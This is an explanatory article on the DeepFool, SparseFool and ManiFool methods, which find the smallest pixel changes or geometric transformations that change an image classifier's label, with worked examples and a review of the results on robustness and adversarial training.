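# SparseFool and ManiFool: measuring how few pixels, or how small a rotation or shift, will fool an image classifier

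## What is a minimal adversarial perturbation, and how does DeepFool look for one?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "whale" or "turtle". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks trained on large sets of labelled pictures. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that someone who knows such a network can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but the network returns a different label. A change chosen to have this effect is called an adversarial perturbation.

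DeepFool, SparseFool and ManiFool look for adversarial perturbations that are as small as possible. DeepFool came first, and adds small amounts to the pixel values. SparseFool keeps the number of altered pixels low, while ManiFool looks for a slight rotation, shift, rescaling or change of viewpoint. All three need access to the network's inner workings because they follow its gradient, the list of numbers giving how fast a score rises or falls as each pixel value changes. The size of the change they find is used to measure robustness. If a tiny change alters the label, the network is not robust at that picture.

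### The smallest change as a minimization problem

A classifier takes an image x as a list of n numbers, one for each pixel and colour, and computes a score for each class. Its answer k(x) is the class with the highest score. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) defines the decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Ties between lower-scoring classes are excluded because they don't affect the label.

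The minimal perturbation is then the solution r of this problem:

minimize ‖r‖ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x),

where ‖r‖ is some measure of the size of r. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, which appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016, posed the problem in this form with ordinary Euclidean length as the measure. They called the length of the solution the robustness of the classifier at x.

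This length is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. If the boundary is smooth where the shortest route meets it, the two meet at a right angle. If the route arrived at a slant, part of the movement would run alongside the boundary, and dropping that part would shorten the route. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses this right-angle property to test whether a perturbation can be minimal.

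No formula gives the minimal perturbation for a deep network. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe the problem as non-convex and NP-hard, so a search can settle on a poor solution, and no known exact method stays fast as networks grow. Exact methods exist for some kinds of network, but they take too much computation at the usual sizes. Practical methods therefore return a change that fools the network, without proving that no smaller one exists. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) states formally that the size of any such change is an upper bound on the true minimum. Any error in the search therefore makes the network look more robust than it is.

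### Four measures of size

Which perturbation is smallest depends on how size is measured, and four measures are in common use. The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many values change. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. Changing one pixel value by 3 and another by −4 gives sizes of 2, 7, 5 and 4 under these measures, respectively. The choice of measure strongly affects the kind of perturbation found, which is easiest to see with a classifier that has a flat boundary.

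### The step for a flat boundary

A classifier with two classes can use a single score f(x) for an image x, positive for one class and negative for the other. The decision boundary is where f(x) = 0. If f is linear, then f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of fixed weights, b is a constant, and w·x multiplies each weight by the matching pixel value and adds the results. The boundary is then flat. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a "hyperplane" in more.

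Adding r to the image changes the score by w·r. To reach the boundary, this change has to cancel the present score, so w·r = −f(x). Of all the changes with a given Euclidean length, the one that points along w (or directly against it) moves the score furthest. The shortest r is therefore a multiple of w, and solving for the multiple gives

r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖²

with length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. This is DeepFool's basic step, and for a linear classifier it is exact.

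For example, suppose f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and the starting point is (3, 4), where f = 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Here w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖² = 25, so r = −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4. Adding r to the starting point gives (0.6, 0.8), where f = 0.

If we measure size with the ℓ1 norm instead, every unit of change counts equally, whichever coordinate it is in. Lowering x₁ by one unit lowers the score by 3, and lowering x₂ by one unit lowers it by 4, so the smallest change is (0, −5), which lowers only x₂. The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest change to any coordinate, so x₁ can change as much as x₂ without increasing the norm. The smallest change therefore lowers both coordinates equally.

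| Measure | Smallest change that reaches the boundary | Its size |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | (0, −5), or equally (−6.67, 0) | 1 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −5) | 5 |
| ℓ2 | (−2.4, −3.2) | 4 |
| ℓ∞ | (−2.86, −2.86) | 2.86 |

These sizes follow from a general rule that Croce and Hein state. The distance to a flat boundary in a given norm is |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of w. The divisor is the largest absolute weight for ℓ1 (20/4 = 5), the Euclidean length of w for ℓ2 (20/5 = 4), and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ (20/7 ≈ 2.86).

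These differences are small with two coordinates, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If every weight were 1 and the score were 1,000, lowering every value by less than 0.007, on a scale from 0 to 255, would reach the boundary. Reaching it by changing a single value would take a shift of 1,000, which the scale does not allow. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ methods exploit the fact that many tiny changes can add up to a large effect on the score.

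### Curved boundaries and many classes

A deep network's boundary is not a hyperplane, so DeepFool linearizes the network at the current point, takes the shortest step to the approximation's boundary, and repeats from the new point. The gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of w, so each step is −f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖². The loop stops when the label changes, and the sum of the steps is the perturbation.

To see how the repetition works, let f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, whose boundary is the circle of radius 1 around the origin, and start again at (3, 4), at distance 5 from the origin. The boundary is 4 away, but the first step covers only 2.4, because the linear approximation assumes a constant slope while the function gets less steep towards the circle. The next steps bring the point to distances of about 1.49, 1.08 and 1.003 from the origin. The point gets closer to the circle but never crosses it. Moosavi-Dezfooli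 and colleagues saw the same behaviour in networks, so they multiplied the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image just over the boundary. They also note that the two-class procedure is a version of Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated linear approximation.

In the circle example, every gradient points along the same line, so DeepFool finds the right direction. In general, the gradient changes direction between steps, so the path bends, and DeepFool does nothing to pull it back towards the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues said that the method is greedy and does not guarantee the optimal perturbation, though they believed its results came close.

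When there are more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary between the original class and each other class, then steps towards the nearest boundary. It estimates each distance by dividing the gap between the two classes' scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. If that class trails the original by 2 and the gradient difference has length 1, its boundary is about 2 away. If another class trails by 3 but the gradient difference has length 3, its boundary is only about 1 away, so DeepFool steps towards that one. It recalculates the distances at each step, so the target class can change.

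### Why a flat approximation can work

DeepFool would be of little use if decision boundaries bent sharply within the length of a single step. The main evidence that they don't comes from *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks* (CVPR 2018), by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and two networks, LeNet and NiN. For each image, they found the nearest boundary point they could and computed the principal curvatures there, which describe how sharply the boundary bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For both networks, the large majority of the curvatures were close to zero, though the boundary was clearly curved in a small number of directions.

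A flat approximation to a boundary of curvature κ is off by roughly κt²/2 at a distance t from the point where the two touch, so halving the distance quarters the error. DeepFool's ℓ2 perturbations are short, so even a moderately curved boundary stays close to its approximation over that distance, and the next linearization corrects much of the remaining error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps, which is indirect evidence that the approximation is accurate over such short distances.

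However, flatness in most directions is less reassuring than it sounds, because adversarial perturbations lie disproportionately in the curved ones. The curved directions are largely the same from one image to another, and they are also the directions in which networks are most sensitive. Fawzi and colleagues collected 200 shared curved directions, out of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and measured the share of a perturbation's length that lies within them. It was 0.25 for random noise, compared with 0.64 for adversarial perturbations on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN.

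Later measurements support this. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found that curvature in newer networks was notably larger along adversarial directions than along random ones. It also searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images for adversarial perturbations at right angles to one another, and found 50 for every image, at distances that grew only slowly. Perfectly flat boundaries could hardly produce this, because ten classes give nine boundaries around an image, and nine hyperplanes offer at most nine such directions (leaving aside the limits on pixel values). So the boundary near an image must bend, even if a flat approximation works well for a short step.

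Paiton and colleagues also object that the curvature formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's doctoral thesis, which Fawzi and colleagues also print, omits a step that scales the gradient to unit length. The formula gives badly wrong answers on spheres, where the right answer is known. This may have little effect on the flatness result. A version that restores the scaling did much better in the same test, and its remaining errors are the size one would expect from adding a single spurious zero to an otherwise correct list of curvatures. If the original experiments scaled the gradient, as the standard definition requires, the finding of many flat directions and a few curved ones still holds.

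### The 2016 results, and what DeepFool leaves out

In DeepFool's first results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average perturbation had 0.27% of the image's length in the ℓ2 norm for a network called CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet. The fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack that moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, needed 3.5% and 4.7%. Using ℓ2 somewhat favors DeepFool in this comparison, since equal changes to all pixels suit the ℓ∞ norm. Measured in ℓ∞ on smaller images, DeepFool's perturbations were still smaller, by a factor of about two to three. Szegedy's original method came much closer to DeepFool in size but took far longer, more than 50 seconds per image against DeepFool's 1.1 for the NiN network on CIFAR-10.

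Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also showed the benefit of keeping perturbations small in adversarial training, where a network learns to classify perturbed images correctly. Further training on DeepFool's images made their networks more robust, by about 40% for NiN, while training on images from the fast gradient sign method sometimes made them less robust. This is probably because a large perturbation can turn a handwritten 1 into something that really looks like a 7, so the network learns from a wrong label.

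In its usual ℓ2 form, DeepFool changes nearly every pixel slightly, because each step is a multiple of the gradient and few of the gradient's entries are zero. It therefore doesn't show how few pixels are enough to fool a classifier. The ℓ1 version concentrates the change on a few pixels, but the changes become so large that they run into the limits on pixel values. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) designed *SparseFool* to deal with this problem.

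DeepFool also only adds values to pixels. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees moves most of its edges, so the pixel-by-pixel difference can be large even though the scene is the same. DeepFool cannot restrict its search to rotations, and the length of its perturbation does not correspond to an angle. The minimization problem itself can accommodate rotations. *The Robustness of Deep Networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) states it for any set of permitted changes, with a measure of size suited to that set. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2017) introduced ManiFool to search for the smallest geometric transformation that fools a classifier. DeepFool, SparseFool and ManiFool all come from the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard worked on all three.

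## How does SparseFool fool a classifier by changing few pixels?

SparseFool uses DeepFool to find a nearby point on the decision boundary, then searches for a change to only a few pixels that moves the image across the boundary. It has to replace the ℓ0 problem, which minimizes the number of changed pixels, with an easier one and keep every pixel value within its valid range.

### Why ℓ1 stands in for ℓ0

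Minimizing ℓ0, the number of changed pixels, is hard because it requires choosing which pixels to change as well as how far to change them. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and there are about 3 × 10⁴⁰ ways to pick ten of them. The gradient is little help because shrinking a change from 50 to 49 leaves the count the same, and the count drops only when the change reaches exactly zero. The problem is NP-hard, as Modas and colleagues note, so they minimized ℓ1 instead.

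The link between the two measures is easiest to see with two values. Suppose only one of them may change, by at most 1 in either direction. The permitted changes form a cross centred on zero. Joining the four tips of the cross gives a diamond, which contains exactly the changes with an ℓ1 size of at most 1. The diamond is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This makes the minimization easy when the boundary is flat. The diamond's corners lie on the axes, where only one value changes, and as the diamond grows, it normally touches a flat boundary first at a corner. This is why the ℓ1 solution for f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 changed x₂ alone.

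For a deep network, a perturbation with a small ℓ1 norm isn't necessarily sparse. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) points to ℓ1 attacks that fool networks with perturbations spread over many pixels. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) compared norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2 and found that the changes were most concentrated near p = 1.3, not at p = 1. They attribute this mainly to using a different algorithm at p = 1 than above it, so the choice of search method can matter as much as the choice of norm.

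### Why ℓ1-DeepFool fails

At each step, the ℓ1 version of DeepFool changes only the pixel value with the steepest slope. Modas and colleagues tried it on VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet. It fooled the network almost 100% of the time and changed only 0.037% of the pixels on average, or about 19 pixels in a 224-by-224 image. But many of the new values fell outside the 0 to 255 range, so the results were not valid images. When they clipped these values to the nearest limit, the fooling rate fell to 13%.

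Clipping has little effect on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations because they change each value only slightly, so few values leave the valid range. In a sparse perturbation, each changed pixel accounts for much of the movement toward the decision boundary, so clipping even one can keep the image from crossing it.

Clipping after every step, instead of once at the end, did not help either. With a flat boundary, for example, ℓ1-DeepFool can get stuck. Once the value with the steepest slope has reached its limit, the method chooses it again at the next step, clipping cancels the change, and the image stays the same. The method needs a way to change other pixels instead.

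More recent attacks have the same weakness. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped how far each value could move. Attacks that stayed within the cap throughout the search succeeded up to 88 percentage points more often than attacks whose results were clipped afterwards.

### The algorithm

SparseFool builds the box constraint into the problem from the start:

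minimize ‖r‖₁ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x) and l ≤ x + r ≤ u,

where l and u are the lower and upper limits for each value. It then repeats four steps:

1. Run ordinary ℓ2-DeepFool from the current image x. DeepFool stops just after the label changes, so its end point, x_B, lies very close to the decision boundary.
2. Compute the boundary's normal at x_B, which is the direction at right angles to it. This is w = ∇f_new(x_B) − ∇f_old(x_B), the gradient of the new class's score minus the gradient of the old one's.
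3. Replace the boundary with the flat surface through x_B at right angles to w, and find the smallest ℓ1 change that reaches this surface within the limits.
4. Check the label. If it has not changed, start again from the new point.

SparseFool uses DeepFool's perturbation only to find a point on the decision boundary, then discards the perturbation. It linearizes the boundary around that point, whereas DeepFool linearizes the classifier around the current image.

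The third step changes one value at a time. The remaining gap is w·(x_B − x), and moving value d by one unit closes |w_d| of it. SparseFool takes the value with the largest |w_d| and moves it by the gap divided by |w_d|, in the direction of the sign of w_d. If this would take the value past its limit, SparseFool stops it at the limit, excludes it for the rest of the step, and continues with the next largest |w_d|.

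For a flat boundary, this procedure gives the exact ℓ1 minimum, because the smallest total change that reaches the boundary comes from changing the steepest value as much as possible before moving to the next. At most one value therefore stops partway. All the others either stay as they were or go to a limit, which is why SparseFool's changed pixels tend to be conspicuous.

### A worked example

Suppose an image has three values between 0 and 1, x = (0.5, 0.9, 0.2), with w = (1, 4, 2) and a gap of 0.5 to close.

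The second value has the largest weight, so SparseFool changes it first. Closing the whole gap would mean raising it by 0.5/4 = 0.125, to 1.025, which is over the limit. SparseFool instead raises it by 0.1, to 1, which closes 0.4 of the gap and leaves 0.1. The third value has the next largest weight, and raising it by 0.1/2 = 0.05 closes the rest. The result is (0.5, 1, 0.25), and the total change has an ℓ1 size of 0.15.

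ℓ1 without limits would raise the second value by the full 0.125. Clipping then brings it back to 1, and the image falls short of the boundary by 0.1.

Because SparseFool minimizes ℓ1 size, it can change more values than necessary, even when the boundary is perfectly flat. In the example, raising the third value alone by 0.25 would close the whole gap, because 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. But this change has an ℓ1 size of 0.25, which is larger than that of the two-value solution, so SparseFool returns the two-value solution. SparseFool ranks values by slope alone. To change as few as possible, it would have to rank them by slope multiplied by the room they have left, which gives 0.5, 0.4 and 1.6 here.

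### Aiming past the boundary

In many cases a single round did not change the label, though Modas and colleagues had expected it to be enough. They attribute this to boundaries being flat only locally. DeepFool's perturbation is roughly the shortest that reaches the boundary. A perturbation that changes only a few values is longer in Euclidean distance, so it is more likely to leave the region where the flat approximation holds.

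Later measurements suggest that the approximation can be very poor for large changes to single pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the predicted effect of changing one more pixel to an extreme value, based on the gradient, with the actual effect. On five ImageNet networks, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.21 to 0.04, so the predicted size was almost useless. These measurements were taken partway through a different attack, when other pixels had already changed, so they may not apply exactly to SparseFool, but they help explain why SparseFool needs several rounds.

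SparseFool also has a parameter, λ, that makes it aim beyond the boundary. It replaces the surface through x_B with a parallel one through x + λ(x_B − x), where λ is at least 1, which multiplies the gap by λ. In the worked example, λ = 3 raises the gap to 1.5, and the solution becomes (0.5, 1, 0.75), which still changes two values but moves the third much further. With λ = 5, the gap is 2.5, and all three values have to go to 1.

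A larger λ leaves more margin for a curved boundary, so SparseFool succeeds more often and needs fewer rounds, sometimes only one, but it changes more pixels. Modas and colleagues found this trade-off using 4,000 ImageNet images and the Inception-v3 network. They used λ = 1 for handwritten digits and λ = 3 for CIFAR-10.

### Results on ImageNet

In the main test, SparseFool fooled all four networks on every one of 4,000 ImageNet images. For comparison, Modas and colleagues set randomly chosen values to 0 or 255, changing the median number of values that SparseFool changed in each colour channel.

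| Network | Pixels changed by SparseFool (median) | Seconds per image | Fooling rate of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.18% | 5.1 | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23% | 8.1 | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.29% | 10.1 | 14.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.14% | 4.9 | 9.6% |

In a 224-by-224 image, these shares are roughly 70 to 145 pixels. The random changes show that SparseFool's success depends on which pixels it picks, but they are too weak a baseline to show whether fewer pixels would have been enough.

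Staying within the valid range requires changing more pixels. On VGG-16, SparseFool changed about five times as many pixels as ℓ1-DeepFool did before clipping (0.18% against 0.037%, though the first figure is a median and the second an average).

### Making the changes harder to see

A few changed pixels can stand out if they turn pure white or bright red. SparseFool can limit this without changing the algorithm by narrowing the box constraint, so that each value stays within ±δ of its original as well as between 0 and 255.

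Modas and colleagues tried a range of δ on 100 ImageNet images with ResNet-101, and SparseFool fooled the network every time. Very small limits forced it to change more pixels, but above a δ of about 25 the number hardly changed. A user can therefore make the pixels much less conspicuous by lowering δ to about 25, while changing almost no more of them. This is surprising because, if the boundary were flat, changing a value several times as much would move the image several times as far towards it, so fewer values should be enough. A likely explanation is that a pixel's effect on a real network doesn't keep growing in proportion to the change.

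Shirian and colleagues found something similar in three newer attacks that limit or minimize the ℓ1 norm. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success when each change was capped at 32 or less on the 0-to-255 scale. But the changes spread out, nearly tripling the effective number of changed values, a measure that gives little weight to tiny changes.

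### Transfer between networks

Modas and colleagues also tested whether perturbations made for one network would fool another, and found fooling rates from 8.2% to 28.2%. They took this as a sign that the networks share some information about what matters in an image, though most of each perturbation is specific to the network it was made for.

The random changes from the earlier test make even this modest conclusion look doubtful. The last row of the table repeats their fooling rates.

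| Perturbation made for | Fools VGG-16 | Fools ResNet-101 | Fools DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 25.3% | 100% | 12.1% |
| DenseNet-161 | 28.2% | 17.5% | 100% |
| No network (random changes) | 18.2% | 13.2% | 14.5% |

Three of the six transfer rates are lower than the rate for random changes to the same network. In the other three cases, a perturbation made for a network that needed more changed pixels was used on one that needed fewer. The number of changed pixels could therefore explain at least part of this pattern, which Modas and colleagues describe as better transfer from larger architectures to smaller ones. The comparison with random changes is imperfect, because those changes all set pixels to extreme values and their number depended on the network under attack. A fair test would use random changes that match each transferred perturbation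 in both number and size.

### Where the changed pixels lie

In ImageNet pictures of animals, SparseFool tended to change pixels around the head. For example, it made three networks label a Chihuahua as a French bulldog and an ostrich as a crane, each time changing pixels around the parts of the animal that a person would find important. The changed pixels were not concentrated on a particular feature, such as the eyes or ears, and their arrangement differed between networks.

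In CIFAR-10 images, the altered pixels sometimes resembled features of the new class. When the label changed from "bird" to "plane", they seemed to form parts of a plane, such as the wings or tail. When the new label was "deer", they often lay around the head in a way that suggested antlers.

If this pattern is real, sparse perturbations could help show which features a network relies on. However, the evidence comes from looking at selected images. Modas and colleagues did not measure how often the changes fell on the head, or how often they would land there by chance in pictures where the animal fills much of the frame.

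### Does adversarial training help?

Modas and colleagues concluded that adversarial training improves robustness to sparse perturbations only slightly. They based this on a single network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with ℓ∞ perturbations. SparseFool changed a median of 1.27% of the pixels (about 13 in a 32-by-32 image) to fool an ordinary ResNet-18, and 2.44% (about 25) to fool the adversarially trained one.

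In the doctoral thesis *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) reports that the training perturbations moved each value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. SparseFool still fooled the network on every image, and it took 0.3 seconds per image instead of 0.69. Modas attributes the speed to flatter decision boundaries after adversarial training, which make SparseFool's approximation more accurate.

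Near doubling is arguably more than a slight improvement. The bigger problem is that the network never trained on sparse perturbations, and learning to ignore small changes to every pixel prepares it poorly for large changes to a few. The thesis's narrower conclusion, that robustness under one norm does not guarantee robustness under another, fits the evidence better.

In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) trained networks directly on sparse perturbations. Their attack uses the gradient to adjust both the choice of pixels and their new values, and it is fast enough to run throughout training. They used it in standard adversarial training (sAT) and in sTRADES, which also penalizes the network for giving different outputs on the clean and perturbed versions of an image. The attack could change more pixels during training than in the tests.

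They then measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20 pixels, about 2% of the image. An image counted as correct only if neither the new attack nor a gradient-free random search fooled the network. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* later retested many of the same networks with another new attack, on a subset of the test images.

| Training perturbations | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at 20 pixels (Zhong and Liu) | Robust accuracy in the 2026 retest |
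|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 0.0% | – |
| ℓ∞ | 84.6–92.4% | 5.3–6.7% | 3.1–8.5% |
| ℓ2 | 89.8–95.2% | 4.9–14.1% | 6.4–11.8% |
| ℓ1 | 76.2–80.7% | 16.8–16.9% | – |
| Sparse (sAT) | 84.5% | 36.2% | 34.8% |
| Sparse (sTRADES) | 89.8% | 61.7% | 58.0% |

Adversarial training can help a lot if it uses the right kind of perturbation. The sTRADES network classified 61.7% of the images correctly under attack, compared with about 5% to 7% for the ℓ∞-trained networks, and it lost only about four percentage points of accuracy on unperturbed images. The training attack also has to be strong. Two networks trained on sparse perturbations from an older, weaker attack scored only 2.4% and 4.5%.

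These scores are upper limits, since a better attack could lower them. In the retest, combining the new attack with the earlier ones image by image lowered sTRADES's score to 56.3%, still far above the score of any network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 perturbations.

SparseFool makes the adversarially trained networks look more robust than they are. Zhong and Liu trimmed its perturbations to 20 pixels and measured accuracies of 17.5% for the ordinary network, 49% to 55% for the ℓ∞-trained ones, and 88.3% for sTRADES. Stronger attacks remove most of the large benefit that ℓ∞ training appears to give in this test. Part of the problem is that sparse training makes the gradient unreliable, which puts any method that follows it at a disadvantage. On the sTRADES network, pixels that the gradient ranked highly tended to be worse choices than those it ranked low.

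Duhme and colleagues provide weaker evidence in the same direction. They trained nine kinds of network on ℓp perturbations, with p drawn at random between 1 and 2, using four image datasets. After this training, attacks with p near 1 had to change a much larger share of the pixels to cut accuracy to a third of its normal level, and for some networks they changed almost the whole image. Duhme and colleagues infer that adversarial training works especially well against sparse attacks. But their attacks limited the ℓp norm and did not try to minimize the number of pixels changed, so a different method might still have succeeded by changing only a few.

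Even sparse training protects a network mainly against the pattern of pixel changes it was trained on. The sTRADES network, which was trained on changes to scattered pixels, had a robust accuracy of 26.7% when Zhong and Liu confined the changes to a single block of 5 by 5 pixels. A network trained on such blocks reached 55.9%.

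## How does ManiFool measure robustness to rotation, shift and change of viewpoint?

Like DeepFool, ManiFool follows the gradient towards the decision boundary, but it moves only to rotated, shifted or otherwise transformed copies of the original picture. In one example from Kanbak and colleagues, a barely visible transformation made AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, label a sorrel horse as a basset hound.

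### Measuring the size of a transformation

The angle of a rotation and the length of a shift in pixels are the obvious measures, but they don't work for a transformation that combines the two, because there is no natural way to convert degrees to pixels. They also don't take into account how much the transformation changes a particular image. Rotating a plain disc about its centre changes nothing, but rotating a page of text by the same angle moves almost every edge.

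The Euclidean distance between the original and transformed pixels depends on the picture, but it can stop growing once an object has moved clear of its old position. *Measuring Robustness of Classifiers to Geometric Transformations* (Kanbak, 2017), the master's thesis behind ManiFool, gives the example of a shape on a black background. A 50-pixel shift produces the same distance as a quarter turn, although the turn clearly changes the picture more.

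In a row of black pixels (value 0) with one white pixel (value 1), shifting the white pixel by one place changes two values by 1, so the Euclidean distance between the two images is √2, or about 1.41. Shifting it by five places also changes two values by 1, so the distance is the same even though the shift is larger. Moving the pixel one place at a time and adding up the distances gives 5√2, or about 7.07, and this total keeps growing with the shift.

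All the transformed versions of an image I form its transformation manifold, a curved surface in the space of all images. ManiFool measures the size of a transformation by the geodesic distance between I and its transformed version, which is the length of the shortest path between them that stays on this surface. It divides this distance by the Euclidean length of the image, ‖I‖, to make distances comparable between bright and dark pictures.

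The surface has as many dimensions as the transformation has adjustable numbers. Rotations have one and shifts have two. Similarity transformations, which combine rotation, shift and rescaling, have four. Affine transformations add shear and unequal stretching, which makes six, and projective transformations add perspective, which makes eight. A projective transformation can reproduce a change of viewpoint exactly only if the scene is flat, like a poster. Walking around a solid object reveals surfaces that the original image doesn't show, so rearranging its pixels can't produce the new view.

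For a classifier k, the robustness at image I is then

Δ(I) = min d(τ) subject to k(I_τ) ≠ k(I),

where τ is a transformation, I_τ is the transformed image, and d(τ) is the normalized geodesic distance between I and I_τ. The invariance score is the average, over many images, of the distances that ManiFool finds. A higher score means a more robust network, although the score is too high wherever the search misses the smallest transformation.

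Scores above 1 are normal. For one ImageNet picture in Kanbak's thesis, the distances were 4.7 for a similarity transformation, 4.4 for an affine one and 4.2 for a projective one. They decrease in this order because every similarity transformation is also affine, and every affine one is also projective, so each larger set has more transformations to search. These distances are not directly comparable with the far smaller ones DeepFool found, because DeepFool's were measured in a straight line.

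### Finding a direction

Let f be the score of the original class minus the score of another class. ManiFool has to bring f down to zero. DeepFool would step against the gradient ∇f, but that would change pixels independently, so the result would not be a rotated or shifted copy of the picture.

ManiFool therefore projects the gradient onto the tangent space, the flat surface that touches the manifold at the current image. A matrix J describes this surface. It has one column for each adjustable number, and the column lists how fast every pixel value changes as that number increases. The projected step is

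u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f.

Here Jᵀ∇f is the rate at which f changes with each adjustable number, and (JᵀJ)⁻¹ corrects for how strongly each number affects the pixels. The result is the combination of small rotations, shifts and so on whose effect on the pixels comes closest to −∇f.

Suppose an image has three pixels and only rotation is allowed, with J = (2, −1, 2) and ∇f = (1, 1, 3). Then JᵀJ = 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 and Jᵀ∇f = 2 − 1 + 6 = 7, so u = −7/9. A positive turn would raise f, so ManiFool turns the image in the negative direction. This lowers the first and third pixels, which reduces f, but raises the second, which increases f. ManiFool can't avoid that increase because a rotation changes all three pixels together.

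ManiFool next divides u by its length. If the image can only rotate, u is a single number and only its sign remains, so −7/9 becomes −1. If the image can also shift along one axis, and the column of J for that shift is (0, 2, 1), the projection gives u = (−7/9, −1), which normalizes to about (−0.61, −0.79). This direction sets the proportions of rotation and shift, but not how far to go.

### Taking the step

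ManiFool sets the length of each step with a line search, which tries a range of lengths and keeps the one that lowers f most. Kanbak had found that a fixed length worked badly, because long steps sometimes moved the image away from the boundary and short ones made the search slow. The published method also uses momentum, adding a fraction of the previous step to the new one. Kanbak and colleagues report that line search and momentum made the results more accurate and the search less likely to get stuck.

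The step still has to become a real transformation. ManiFool builds a matrix X from the step and takes its matrix exponential,

exp(X) = I + X + X²/2 + X³/6 + …,

where I is now the identity matrix, which leaves every point where it is. The result acts on the positions of the pixels, not on their values. For a rotation by an angle t, stopping after the first two terms would give a matrix with rows (1, −t) and (t, 1). This turns the picture but also enlarges it by a factor of √(1 + t²), which is 12% for t = 0.5 radians (about 29°). The full series gives rows (cos t, −sin t) and (sin t, cos t), which is a pure rotation.

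ManiFool then checks the label of the new image. If the label has not changed, ManiFool computes a new gradient and a new J for that image and takes another step. When the label changes, ManiFool combines all the steps into a single transformation. Transforming an image blurs it slightly because the new pixels fall between the old ones, so Kanbak recommends applying the combined transformation to the original image each time instead of transforming an already blurred copy.

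With many classes, ManiFool runs a separate search for each of the most likely alternative classes and keeps the transformation with the smallest geodesic distance. Each run stops as soon as the label changes, even if the new label is not the run's target. The version in the thesis worked more like DeepFool and chose the nearest class again at every step. Separate runs avoid a problem with that version, which could swing back and forth between two classes whose gradients pointed in opposite directions.

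### Estimating the distance

Finding the exact shortest path on the manifold is slow, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so ManiFool treats the direct path as the shortest. It takes the single tangent vector that leads from the original image to the final one, divides it into short pieces, maps each piece back onto the manifold, and adds up the Euclidean distances between neighbouring images. The score therefore depends only on the final transformation, not on any detours during the search.

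Kanbak tested this shortcut on 200 handwritten digits with three random shifts each. The estimates had a correlation of 0.9988 with those of a slower method that searches a grid for the shortest path. They were 0.11 lower on average, against a mean distance of 2.52, because straight lines between sampled points are shorter than the curved path they approximate. A constant error like this does not matter when comparing networks. But the test covered only shifts, and for a combination of rotation, shift and rescaling, the direct path may not be the shortest, which would make the estimate too high.

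### Comparing ImageNet networks

Kanbak and colleagues used ManiFool to compare seven networks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures: AlexNet, three VGG networks with 11, 13 and 16 layers, and three ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. Within the VGG and ResNet families, deeper networks were more invariant to both similarity and affine transformations.

Deeper networks were not always more invariant when compared across families, however. ResNet-18 was less invariant than VGG-16 despite having more layers. Having more parameters did not guarantee greater invariance either, since VGG-16 has more than ResNet-50 but was less invariant. Even within a family, the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth, because deeper networks are usually more accurate too. In Kanbak's thesis, the three ResNets' error rates on ordinary images fell from 30.2% to 26.7% to 23.9% as depth increased.

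The scores may also partly reflect how a network reacts to black areas at the edges of the picture, and not only to the object's new position. Rotating or shifting a picture can leave empty areas, which Kanbak and colleagues filled with black where necessary.

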